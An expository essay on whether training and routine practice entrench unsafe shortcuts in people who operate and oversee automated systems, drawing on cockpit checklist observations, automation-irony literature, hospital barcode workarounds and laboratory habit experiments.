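# Whether Training Can Entrench Unsafe Shortcuts in People Who Operate and Oversee Automated Systems

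## How operators are trained, and the claim to be tested

An operator is a person who runs, monitors or checks an automated system and can intervene in it. Examples include airline pilots, who use an autopilot for most of the route, nuclear control room staff, and software developers who approve the steps an AI program proposes. Operators learn their work through written procedures, simulator drills and checklists. This training prepares them for events they may never face, but it may also entrench a shortened or wrong way of working that gives the right result on ordinary days and fails when the operator is distracted or surprised.

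Before landing, one pilot reads "landing gear" from a checklist and the other answers "down, three green", meaning that three green lights show each set of wheels locked in place. Suppose the second pilot has slipped into answering without looking at the lights. The wheels nearly always come down when a pilot moves the lever, so the answer can stay true for hundreds of flights. The colleague reading the checklist hears the same words whether or not the pilot looked. When a light eventually stays dark, the pilot still says "three green".

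Pilots do sometimes answer like this. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports what Berman, an airline pilot, saw from the observer's seat on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. On 43 occasions a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, answered before looking, or declared an item correct when it was not. One first officer never looked up from the card to the overhead panel. A captain answered "On" for an air supply that was off. Dismukes and Berman suggest that checking habits erode slowly because skipping a check usually has no consequence, since the switch was already in the right place. They call their explanations "somewhat speculative", with reason, because Berman worked alone and judged where pilots were looking by how their heads turned.

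### Why people still watch the machine

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the operator's position. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. Some tasks stay with the operator because automating them would cost too much, or because the public will not accept a dangerous plant with nobody in charge. Most of the argument concerns abnormal conditions, in which the operator must notice that the automatic control has gone wrong and then either call someone more experienced or take over.

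Both duties are harder than they look. The operator has to judge whether the automatic control is doing its job well, even though the company installed it because it does that job better than a person. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The pilot who says "three green" is doing much the same thing aloud. Taking over is hard because manual skill fades without use, and people retrieve knowledge less well when they seldom need it. Yet the operator tends to have to take over when the process is already going wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

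Bainbridge recommends simulators as a remedy, but within limits, because "unknown faults cannot be simulated" and engineers may not know how a plant would behave even in a fault they can predict. Training for extreme situations should therefore teach general strategies. For failures that leave little time, Bainbridge also sees a use for overlearned manual responses, which operators must practise often on a realistic simulator. These two recommendations are in tension, since a drilled response is fast because the operator does not stop to think. Bainbridge also finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

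*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument from automation to training and procedures. Engineers use both to limit variation in how people work, but the paper treats that variation as an asset without which few of the usual remedies would work. If that is right, a departure from the written steps is not a fault in itself, and counting departures does not show how many were dangerous.

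*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human direction. Agents repeatedly ask users for permission, and users can develop approval fatigue, the paper's term for no longer paying close attention to what they approve. This is a position paper that relies on other people's studies, but the situation it describes resembles the cockpit in that a person gives routine answers to routine prompts, and those answers are nearly always fine.

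### Procedure, drill and checklist

A written procedure sets out the steps of a task in order. According to the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator, a good procedure covers what the steps should achieve, when they apply, who performs each one and how to confirm the result. The FAA also wants crews to understand the reasons behind a procedure. An operator who knows only the order of the steps cannot tell which ones matter when something goes wrong.

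Simulator drills let operators practise what they cannot practise safely or often at work, and they usually end in a pass or a fail. US nuclear plants train operators on what federal regulations (eCFR) call a plant-referenced simulator, which models the plant's systems, includes its operating consoles and lets trainees use the plant's own procedures. Licence candidates take one exam on a control-room simulator and another on paper, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort*. Under grading rules that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2021, one "critical performance deficiency" in the simulator exam loses the candidate three points, and more than one means failure. Licensed operators then take an operating test every year, under a rule that FindLaw reproduces. Airline pilots return to the simulator every six months for two days of training and testing,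 according to The Points Guy's *How pilots use flight simulators*, because engine failures and fires are too rare to learn on the job.

A checklist guards against forgetting. In two-pilot crews, one pilot commonly reads out each item, and the other verifies it and replies. The crew has often already set the switches from memory, so the checklist is a second check of the most important items. The FAA counts landing gear among the critical items that both pilots should confirm, and it lists failure to verify settings visually as a common checklist error.

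In all three, a colleague or examiner can easily observe a switch moving, a score or a spoken reply, but it is much harder to see whether the operator looked. An unsafe shortcut, one that drops a check needed only in rare cases the operator cannot identify beforehand, can therefore go unnoticed.

### Transfer of training

Training is useful only if it carries over to the job. Psychologists call this transfer, and it can help or hurt. When a driver who has spent ten years in a manual car rents an automatic, the habits of reading traffic and checking mirrors still help. But as the car slows, the driver's left foot reaches for the missing clutch, hits the wide brake pedal, and throws everyone forward. The FAA's *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* calls the helpful kind positive transfer and the harmful kind negative transfer, and it warns instructors that good habits are much easier to build at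 the start than bad ones are to correct later. Negative transfer differs from negative training, in which the course itself teaches something false or unsuitable. The driver in this example was taught correctly for the first car.

Ranaudo (2018), in *Simulation Can Be Habit Forming*, describes both kinds from his own career as a pilot. He had more than 1,200 hours as an instructor in the T-38, a supersonic jet trainer, when NASA put him in a C-47, a slow propeller transport with a tail wheel. On his first takeoff attempt he swung from side to side across the runway until his instructor took control. In December 1983 he was captain of a turboprop with 17 passengers when its right engine began to surge just after takeoff, in cloud and a few hundred feet up. He identified the engine, shut it down and landed safely, and he credits years of simulator practice for a reaction he describes as automatic.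 These are two anecdotes from one man, but they show that the same quality, reacting without deliberation, made his jet habits troublesome in the C-47 and was what he needed when the engine failed.

### The claim in four premises

The claim that training can do harm in this way has four premises:

1. Training or routine practice rewards a shortened or wrong action.
2. Repetition makes the action habitual.
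3. Training conditions hide the cases in which the action fails.
4. Distraction removes the deliberate thought that might have corrected it.

The conclusion is that training can entrench unsafe shortcuts by making them so habitual that people take them without deciding to and keep taking them when they no longer fit the situation.

"Rewards" here include passing, saving a minute, or simply meeting no objection. The premise is better supported if people pass drills without making the required look, and less so if examiners watch for the look and fail those who skip it. Evidence from working flights supports the premise. Dismukes and Berman report that crews omitted 113 required verifications while Berman watched, and that only one omission was corrected. But if pilots leave the simulator with sound habits and lose them on the job, daily practice causes the loss and training has at most failed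 to prevent it. The premise covers both training and daily practice, while the conclusion concerns only training, so observations from daily work are not enough on their own to support the conclusion.

A shortcut is evidence of habit if it appears even when the operator has the time and a reason to do the full version. If operators drop it as soon as the stakes rise, they were choosing it. The cockpit data contain some evidence for both. Crews that made more checklist deviations before takeoff also tended to make more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), which looks like a settled way of working, although differences between flights or in what Berman noticed could explain some of the correlation. But Dismukes and Berman also cite an earlier audit of airline flights in which intentional noncompliance made up 54 percent of errors, and a pilot who breaks a rule on purpose is making a choice,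 at least the first few times.

The premise about hidden cases requires that training omit the particular case in which the shortcut fails. The general point that no simulator can contain every fault is not enough. A gear light that stays dark, for example, is a known fault that an instructor could put into a drill. A syllabus that never includes such a fault would support the premise, as would a test so predictable that trainees can prepare the response without doing the check. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix F to Part 121* (2010) publicly lists the manoeuvres for US airline pilots' proficiency check. This is some evidence for the premise, though a pilot who knows that an engine failure is coming may still not know when. Drills that present the failing case without warning would count against the premise, provided trainees then keep up the check.

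Distraction is the hardest premise to test, because it can cause an accident with no shortcut involved. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on an August 2023 landing at Greeley, Colorado, concerns a pilot with 1,247 hours in the type of aircraft he was flying. He was working through his pre-landing check when he thought he saw another aircraft ahead. He searched for it, did not find it, and landed with the wheels up. The warning horn failed to sound in later tests. Nothing in the report points to a trained shortcut, and an interruption during a proper check is enough to explain the accident.

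Other wheels-up landings seem to fit the claim better. In the Aviation Safety Network's *Gear-up landing Accident Beechcraft D95A Travel Air N8950U, Thursday 23 April 2015*, the pilot did the checklist "by rote", moved the flap handle thinking it was the gear handle, and did not confirm the three green lights. An NTSB summary describes two airline transport pilots who hurried through the list. One of them then turned from the gear to an airspeed problem, and later glanced at the indicator and thought he saw "three down". In another NTSB case, a pilot who had put off lowering the gear because of weather ran a checklist "very quickly" on final approach and did not recognise that the wrong lights were lit. An account of the accident day cannot show whether a pilot had rushed the checklist for years or only that once. The proper test is to distract operators who have the shortcut and operators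 who do not, then compare how often they fail. If the two groups fail equally often, the failures are explained by distraction rather than training.

### Weak and strong versions

The weak version of the claim is that training can entrench an unsafe shortcut. A few well-documented cases in which all four premises hold would establish it. The strong version is either that this is common or that training does more harm than good. Individual cases cannot establish either form.

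How common deviations are depends on how one counts them. Dismukes and Berman put them at probably well under one percent of opportunities and stress that crews carried out the great majority of checks properly. Crews across the study averaged 3.2 checklist deviations a flight, which is about 1.6 percent of the 197 items, counting challenges and responses, on one airline's checklists. The rate drops below one percent if each way a pilot can go wrong on an item counts as a separate opportunity. But about half the crews made three or more checklist deviations on a flight. Only some of these deviations were shortcuts, and fewer still were unsafe.

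Testing the claim that training does net harm requires comparing trained people with untrained people, or one kind of training with another. It also requires counting good habits, which repetition fixes just as firmly. Many pilots switch on the taxi light when they receive clearance to land, as a reminder, and Berman watched one who checked that switch at 500 feet on every approach. Ranaudo describes a trial in which pilots practised recovering from extreme attitudes, half starting in a ground simulator and half in a modified Learjet. Those who started in the simulator did consistently better on their final evaluation flights, although simulator training alone did not bring pilots to a satisfactory standard.

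## What makes a shortcut unsafe

A shortcut is a way of doing a task that drops or compresses a step required by the written procedure or the task itself, and usually gives the same result. It is unsafe if it removes a check that matters only in rare cases, and the operator cannot recognize those cases without making the check. For example, skipping the look at the landing-gear lights is unsafe because an approach with one wheel unlocked can look like any other from the cockpit. Anti-ice items also matter only sometimes, but the pilot can tell from the weather when they do, so leaving them out on a hot, clear day is not an unsafe shortcut in this sense.

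This way of judging a shortcut does not depend on the outcome, so answering a checklist item without looking is an unsafe shortcut even when all the lights are green. The psychologist James Reason takes a different view in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*. He groups errors and rule-breaking as "unsafe acts", but later admits that the label is a poor one because only the consequences determine whether such an act was unsafe.

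Negative training, by contrast, is a fault in a course. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues quote the European Aviation Safety Agency's 2015 definition of it as training that "unintentionally introduces incorrect information or invalid concepts" and could therefore make flying less safe. Their study shows how hard the label is to apply. Airline pilots learn to act at the first sign of a stall, in which the wing loses lift. But to practise recovering from a full stall, they may have to keep flying through the warnings, which some training experts feared would ingrain a wrong response. The study tested 40 airline pilots and found that those who had flown past the alarms did not react significantly more slowly to a surprise stall.

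Negative training and unsafe shortcuts only partly overlap. A course can teach pilots a false idea that makes them do too much rather than too little, and a shortcut can develop on the job after a sound course.

### Related terms

A slip is an action that differs from what the person intended, such as when the Beechcraft pilot moved the flap handle instead of the gear handle. The slip went uncaught because the pilot didn't check for the three green lights that confirm the landing gear is down. If the pilot usually skipped that check, skipping it was a shortcut.

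James Reason uses "violation" to mean deliberately breaking a rule, usually without intending harm. A routine violation is habitual corner-cutting, like the track people wear across a park between a bus stop and a station. It is common where the procedure is clumsy and nobody punishes violations or rewards compliance. Not every routine violation removes a check, and some unsafe shortcuts break no rule because the procedure never included the check.

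Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, use "workaround" for an action that departs from rules or from the designers' intentions, typically because the system or the workflow is deficient. The obstacles that led to workarounds in hospitals included flat batteries, smudged labels and computer carts too big for patients' rooms.

The term "practical drift" describes whole organisations. Scott Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, defines it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". In the case he studies, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing all 26 people on board. Almost two years of investigation produced no culprit, and Snook concludes that everyone had behaved much as theory would predict.

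The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'*, Vaughan says she found from the records that NASA had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed it, though she had expected to find that managers broke the rules. Engineers kept fixing a problem with the rubber seals in the boosters, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Before the last launch, engineers advised against going ahead below 53°F, managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, and it can happen even when people carry out every check, because they can change their minds about what counts as a bad result.

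Operators who have lost skill through disuse still attempt the whole task but no longer do it well. Complacent operators check an automated system less often than its known reliability warrants. A complacent pilot may read the instruments properly but too rarely, whereas a pilot with an unsafe shortcut may appear to check them on every flight without ever reading them.

| Term | What it explains that the others do not |
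|---|---|
| Slip | Why someone who knows the right action and intends it does something else |
| Routine violation | Why people keep breaking a rule they know when breaking it saves effort |
| Workaround | Which fault in the equipment or workflow people are trying to get past |
| Practical drift | How an organisation's practice moves away from its rules without anyone deciding that it should |
| Normalisation of deviance | How a group comes to accept a warning sign while following its own decision procedure |
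| Loss of skill | Why an operator who attempts every step still fails |
| Complacency | Why people seldom look at a machine that seldom fails |
| Unsafe shortcut | Why a way of working succeeds on ordinary days and fails in a rare case that looks the same |

### How operators acquire unsafe shortcuts

Operators can learn an unsafe shortcut from an instructor, from a test that rewards it, or, though no one intends to teach it, from using it repeatedly without incident.

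Formal courses have taught wrong responses that later contributed to accidents, but much teaching at work is informal. Reason reports that workers in industries with many written procedures often write their own accounts of how to do a job, known as "black books", and pass them on to newcomers. In a survey of a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, 56 percent of operators and 51 percent of managers used such informal procedures. A black book may well be better than the manual, but if it leaves out a check, a newcomer who learns from it will skip that check without deciding to.

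A test rewards a shortcut when the result is the same whether or not the person made the check. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes this in aircraft maintenance. Supervisors took a mechanic's signature to mean that the mechanic had followed the procedures, while mechanics took it to mean that they had got the job done despite missing tools, missing parts and too little time. The master of the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise relied on an even weaker test. According to Reason, he assumed that the bow doors were shut unless somebody told him otherwise. In March 1987 nobody told him that they were open, and the ferry capsized after leaving Zeebrugge.

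People can learn an unsafe shortcut through repetition alone, without a teacher or a test. Shunters died between the buffers every year, even though British Rail forbade them to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, so the shunter had to stand between the wagons. Reason argues that people who first break a rule like this to get the job done often find the shortcut easier and continue out of habit.

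Most deviations from procedure cause no harm at the time. In a sample of about half their flights, Dismukes and Berman found that 89 percent of deviations had no discernible result beyond a slightly weaker safeguard. If a wheel failed to lock once in 10,000 landings, a pilot who landed 500 times a year would go 20 years, on average, before checking the landing-gear lights mattered.

Improving a course or test could prevent a shortcut that the old version caused, but it may only delay one that develops over years of uneventful flights.

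### Hard cases

Nurses who use a barcode system scan the drug and then the patient's wristband, and a computer warns them if the two don't match. Koppel and colleagues studied these systems at five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They observed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings, joined one hospital's analysis of possible failures and examined a month of computer logs. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. In one type, staff made extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and attached them to carts, doorjambs, clipboards and the scanner, or wore several on a sleeve. A nurse could then pass the computer's check without scanning anything at the bedside.

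Scanning a copy of a patient's wristband barcode is an unsafe shortcut unless the nurse identifies the patient in some other way. Scanning the wristband itself shows who is in the bed, but scanning a copy shows only that the nurse chose the copy that goes with the drug. The computer gives the same confirmation if someone else is in the bed. The practice also can't be detected from the logs. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3 percent of medications and 4.2 percent of patients, but an override means recording a drug as given without a confirming scan, and a copied barcode supplies that scan.

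The logs roughly indicate how rarely the check matters. Over a later year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient, nearly four for every 1,000 times they gave a drug or identified a patient. Only some of those alerts concerned the wrong patient, so a nurse might use copies for hundreds of doses before doing so made a difference.

Koppel and colleagues did not measure errors or harm, so their study shows how the shortcut works but not how many patients it hurt. They also stress that workarounds may be beneficial, neutral or dangerous. A nurse who gives an urgent drug without scanning and records an override skips the same check, but the nurse and anyone who reads the log know it was skipped. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) cites a newer observational study that found barcode problems still rampant. It also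 describes a nurse who copied a drug's label from the hospital's ordering system when the original was smudged.

An expert can safely skip a step that is redundant, because it would never have changed the result. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* (2008) examines why experts deliberately depart from protocol, through observation and interviews with 23 consultant anaesthetists. But it is hard to know that a step is redundant. Confidence is poor evidence of this, since Reason finds that the people most likely to bend rules are young men who rate their own skills highly.

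Whether a check is redundant also depends on what other people do. Hospitals often require a second nurse to confirm a high-risk drug, and Koppel and colleagues found that the second nurse sometimes confirmed it without reviewing it. Each nurse could reasonably regard one of the two checks as spare, but if both skip theirs for that reason, nobody checks the drug. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, generalizes this to systems with several layers of defence. Breaching one layer has no immediate visible effect, and how far one person can safely go depends on which defences others have already breached.

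A crew can also follow its training exactly and be wrong, which Reason calls mistaken compliance. His example is the oil and gas platform Piper Alpha, where a gas line exploded on 6 July 1988. The emergency procedure sent people to the galley area, which lay in the path of a fireball that erupted more than an hour later. Most of those who complied died. Some divers ignored the instruction, went down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat. The people who went to the galley had taken no shortcut. But if a course leaves out a check that the task needs, a crew that follows its training will score perfectly for compliance while unknowingly using an unsafe shortcut.

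A reviewer might approve several thousand lines of AI-written code after reading only the AI program's own summary. The summary is usually accurate, but because it comes from the same source as the code, it is not independent evidence, and the reviewer cannot tell from the summary alone when it is wrong. Reading only the summary is reasonable if the reviewer is choosing which outputs to read in full, or if someone else tests the code thoroughly. It is an unsafe shortcut if other people take the approval to mean that somebody has checked the code.

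### Faults to remove or adaptations to keep

Safety specialists disagree about whether departures from procedure are faults or ways of keeping work going. Dekker sets out two models. In the compliance model, a procedure is the best thought-out and therefore safest way to do a job, and organisations become safer by teaching and enforcing procedures. In the adaptation model, no procedure can specify every circumstance, and safety comes from people who judge well when and how to adapt procedures. The Safety-II school likewise treats safety as the result of collective efforts to adapt to changing conditions, according to *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022).

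Dekker argues that accident records alone cannot show whether following procedure is safer, because just as many departures from procedure may end safely. He cites a study for an aircraft manufacturer that seems to favour compliance, as it identified departure from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Berman's observations of 60 ordinary flights support Dekker's argument, since they recorded 899 deviations of all kinds.

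Following the procedure can also end badly. Dekker's main example is a 1998 airliner crash near Halifax, Nova Scotia, that killed all 229 people on board. After the crew reported smoke, the co-pilot wanted to descend rapidly and dump fuel early so that the aircraft would not be too heavy to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, put off the decision about fuel and insisted on the smoke and fire checklists. The fire then made the aircraft uncontrollable. The co-pilot's plan might not have worked either, but Dekker uses the case to illustrate a double bind, in which people may be blamed for inflexibility if they follow the rules and for disobedience if they adapt and fail. Stricter enforcement makes the double bind worse, because people then wait for more evidence before they adapt and may run out of time.

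Rasmussen agrees that people almost never follow rules to the letter, but his account should worry supporters of adaptation. Every job leaves some freedom in how to do it. Workers look for the way that takes the least effort and managers press for the cheapest, so practice moves towards the boundary of what is safe. Because the other defences still hold, nobody notices how close the boundary is until an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour sets off an accident.

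His remedy is to make the boundary visible and let people learn to cope near it. On the Herald of Free Enterprise, a warning light on the bridge could have shown the master that the doors were open. Reason notes that management had refused to install such lights because of the cost, though the rest of the fleet later got them for a few hundred pounds a ship.

Supporters of compliance must concede that some procedures are bad and that punishment may achieve little. Reason traces nearly 70 percent of human performance problems in the nuclear industry to bad procedures. He also reports a study that tested two explanations of rule-breaking among 182 operators on a North Sea platform. One, based on four factors that included the operators' sense of their own skill and how well the work was planned, explained 64 percent of the variation. The other, based on supervision and punishment, explained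 20 percent. But supervision may have differed little from person to person because all the operators worked on one platform, so the study may understate the effect of supervision.

A shortcut's good record proves little when the case in which it fails is rare. Copied barcodes kept work moving when patients' wristbands were torn or soaked, and using them could have passed for expertise until a copy didn't match the patient in the bed. Dekker, who supports adaptation, warns against treating past success as a guarantee of future safety. He also accepts that giving people leeway to adapt without the skill to do it well leads to more failed adaptations, and says that how to teach this skill "remains elusive". One idea he describes is controlled shedding, in which an airline decides in advance which tasks overloaded pilots should drop first and trains them to do so. Pilots would still take shortcuts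 under pressure, but someone with time to think would have chosen which steps to drop.

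## How repetition fixes a shortcut and distraction exposes it

A new pilot preparing a Boeing 737 for departure has to recall each step and think about its purpose, but an experienced pilot goes over the same panels in a fixed order with little thought. Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi (2001), in *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions*, describe this routine at one airline, where pilots complete more than 50 items silently and from memory. They then use a 13-item checklist to cover the most important ones again.

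### From rule to habit

At first the pilot keeps the rule in mind and chooses each action for what it will achieve, which psychologists call goal-directed control. Each time an action works, it becomes more strongly linked to the cue that came just before it, which can be a place, a time of day or the previous action in a sequence. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) review evidence that such cues can set off a habit even when the person has no goal in mind.

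With more practice, separate actions merge into one. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker, for whom putting the bag in the pot, pouring in the water and filling the cup become the single action of making tea. Once the person starts, the parts follow by themselves. In the cockpit, finishing the flight control test prompts the pilot to check the flaps, which prompts a check of the automatic brakes. Psychologists call the end state automaticity, in which the action starts quickly, needs little attention and is hard to hold back.

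A pilot can stop checking a gauge without interrupting this kind of chain. If moving a hand to one switch is enough to prompt the move to the next, the routine runs to its end whether or not the pilot read the gauge in between. This is an inference from how chaining works, since none of these studies documented a check disappearing, but it would explain how a pilot comes to answer a checklist item without looking.

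### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published an experiment on how a method that keeps working can stop people from finding another. He asked people to measure out an exact amount of water with three jars. In one problem the jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, pour off enough to fill A once, and then pour off enough to fill C twice:

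127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100, or B − A − 2C.

The same formula, B − A − 2C, solved the next several problems. Later problems could also be solved more simply. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, for example, the formula still works, but so does A − C. The formula failed on another problem, which had jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. It gives 42, while A − C gives 25.

Luchins compared people who had worked through the whole series with a control group who started at the later problems. According to the figures that textbooks usually quote, 83 percent of the practised group used the long formula on problems that the short one would have solved, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the controls. On the problem that the long formula cannot solve, 64 percent of the practised group failed to find an answer, compared with 5 percent of the controls.

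The practice problems rewarded one method and left out every case in which it fails, which satisfies the first and third premises. But using the formula was a habit of thought rather than an automatic response, because people still had to do the arithmetic each time. They could also see that 42 was the wrong answer, whereas an operator may not notice that a shortcut has failed.

In *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, Youmans and Ohlsson (2005) ran a similar test by asking 181 psychology students to operate a simulated juice factory. The students had to mix liquid from two tanks as fast as possible without overheating the mixture. The screen showed every temperature twice, once as a colour and once on a gauge. Each student practised with only one display and then ran the factory with both in view. For some students, one display failed halfway through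 each round and showed the incoming liquid as cool whatever its real temperature.

Among students who had practised with the colours, 60 percent completed the first round when the gauges failed, but only 6 percent did when the colours failed. Among those who had practised with the gauges, 70 percent completed it when the colours failed and 23 percent when the gauges failed. Even in the third round, only 36 percent of the colour-trained students succeeded when the colours failed. Yet the experimenters had told all the students beforehand that both displays showed the same information, and that students should switch if one gave them trouble. In a second, smaller experiment, students who had lost the display they knew added less liquid from round to round, which delayed the overheating but did not prevent it.

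Some of this was inexperience, because the students had never practised with the display they now needed. A third group trained on both displays would have shown how much inexperience contributed. Still, neither Luchins nor Youmans and Ohlsson distracted their participants. Practice on cases where one method always worked was enough to make many people miss the alternative, so a trained method can fail without distraction.

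### Do people form habits in the laboratory?

Psychologists have had great trouble demonstrating in people the second premise, that repetition makes an action habitual. The standard test comes from work with rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and watches whether it still presses. After moderate training the rat presses less, which shows that it was pressing to get the food, but after long training it keeps pressing.

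Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried and failed five times to produce this change in people. In one experiment, 74 students learned to respond to signals by pressing a pedal to cancel an unpleasant electric shock to one wrist or the other. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. If practice had made pressing a habit, the second group would have kept pressing for the disconnected wrist more than the first group did, but it did not. Two of the other experiments repeated the only published study that had shown the effect in people. In that study, participants who trained for three days kept working for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while those who trained for one day eased off.

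These failures are evidence against any simple rule that more repetition means more habit. They are weaker evidence against the premise as it applies to operators, because 33 pedal presses are far fewer than the thousands of checks a pilot makes.

*Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick et al., 2019) proposes that people do form habits but usually replace the habitual response with a better one before acting on it, which would explain the failures. Twenty-two people learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar letters, and practised 4,000 times over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the letters. With no time limit, people showed no sign of a habit, learning the new arrangement in about 40 attempts whether they had practised the old one for four days or hardly at all.

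The experimenters then limited how long participants had to think. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The letter appeared at some point in the 1.2 seconds before that last tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds to prepare, people could only guess. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key, and with more time they mostly pressed the right one. In the first 0.3 seconds after an accurate response became possible, four days of practice raised the share of old-key presses by 25 percentage points.

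Hardwick and colleagues model this as a race between two responses. The practised response becomes ready at time T<sub>A</sub> after the letter appears, and the correct one at time T<sub>B</sub>, which is usually later. Both times vary from trial to trial. A person who presses at time t will press the old key if the practised response is ready and the correct one is not. Leaving aside guesses and lapses, the chance of this is

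P(T<sub>A</sub> < t) × P(T<sub>B</sub> > t).

More practice makes T<sub>A</sub> earlier, which widens the interval in which people can make the old response by mistake. In a second experiment, 14 people practised 20,000 times over 20 days. At the shortest workable times, they pressed the old key 10 percentage points more often than the four-day group. But they did not need significantly longer to produce the correct response, so the extra practice seems to have made the habit faster rather than harder to override.

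The 20-day group also slipped without time pressure. They needed 76 attempts to learn the new arrangement, and the experimenters suspect they had kept up the fast pace that worked well in practice. Similarly, an operator who has made a check thousands of times has learned to make it quickly, and may leave no time to reconsider even on a quiet day.

*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) reports that several teams have since repeated the main result. Its own experiment suggests that the result depends on what people have to do instead of the habit. Two groups trained for six days, with 1,440 trials each. One group then had to swap two of its responses. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, these people were right 64 percent of the time on the swapped items and 89 percent on the unchanged ones, and the gap shrank when they had more time. The other group had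 to stop responding whenever the reward had lost its value. They held back about 83 percent of the time even when they had the least time to prepare, and extra time made only a small difference. The study had no lightly trained groups for comparison, so it cannot show how many of the slips came from practice.

Neither task exactly matches an unsafe shortcut, because the operator has to restore a visual check that has dropped out of the routine, rather than swap one movement for another or keep still. We can only guess how time pressure affects that.

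Researchers also disagree about the failed experiments with snacks. Two teams that repeated them found, as de Wit and colleagues had, that three days of training produced no more habit than one. They suggested that the task might create habits so quickly that one day was already enough. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 107 students, using money instead of food so that the spoiled reward cost participants something. Longer training again had no effect on habit. If anything, the students who trained longer showed less habit, since 40 of the 52 who trained for three days clearly adapted to the change, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one. Students who adapted less also tended to find the spoiled reward more attractive, so some of them may have misunderstood the instructions and still wanted it, rather than acting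 out of habit.

Two newer studies did find that habit grew with practice. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (Oh and Collins, 2025) used a task that was more like work. Participants moved a figure through a small maze in three steps. The figure's colour at the first step showed which of two sets of keys applied, and participants had to remember this because the colour then disappeared. One group practised the first set of keys 200 times and another 600 times. Both groups then learned a second set in which two keys had changed places, and finally used the two sets mixed at random. Between about 0.5 and 1.5 seconds into each response, the errors of the longer-trained group leaned more towards the first set. By two to three seconds the difference had largely gone. Participants did not have to respond at a fixed moment, so a habit can appear without a forced pace when a task requires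 people to remember the situation and switch between routines.

The other study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, used a mobile app game and the standard test for habit, which checks whether people keep responding for a reward after it loses its value. Longer training produced more habit. But the more engaged players, who had practised more and earned more, were more likely to adapt when the reward changed. Attention to the task therefore seems to counteract the effect of practice, and a bored operator may be more at risk than a busy one with the same experience.

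The experiments support a narrower form of the second premise. Practice can make a response come readily, but people usually overrule it when they have time and attention to spare. There is much less evidence that practice alone leaves them unable to overrule it. An operator who performs the full check in front of an examiner may therefore still have the shortcut, which can stay hidden until the operator lacks the time or attention to correct it.

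### Why experience gives no warning

People would unlearn an unsafe shortcut quickly if it failed often. The following calculation is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose, as in the earlier landing-gear example, that the fault a check should catch occurs once in 10,000 checks, independently each time. The chance of making n checks without ever meeting it is (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>n</sup>. For a person who makes 2,500 checks,

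0.9999<sup>2,500</sup> ≈ 0.78.

A pilot who lands 500 times a year has about a 78 percent chance of going five years, or 2,500 landings, without encountering the fault. If 100 pilots had all stopped looking for it, about 78 would still have a spotless record after five years. Those 78 would have had the same record if they had looked every time, so neither they nor their employer could tell from results whether they were looking. Even if the fault were ten times as common, about 8 percent of the pilots would go five years without encountering it.

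The pilots who do meet the fault may not learn from it either, because a colleague or a warning horn may catch it first. The shortcut saves a pilot a moment on each of 2,500 landings, and most pilots never face a penalty for taking it.

An airline has much more evidence than any one of its pilots. With 1,000 pilots each landing 500 times a year, it would expect about 50 such faults annually. But pilots benefit from the airline's experience only if someone records those cases and shows them to pilots who have never encountered one.

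### What an interruption does to a routine

Hardwick and colleagues saw the old habit only when they gave people about half a second to respond. An interruption at work usually leaves the operator far longer than that, so slow thinking cannot be the whole explanation, and memory accounts for much of the rest.

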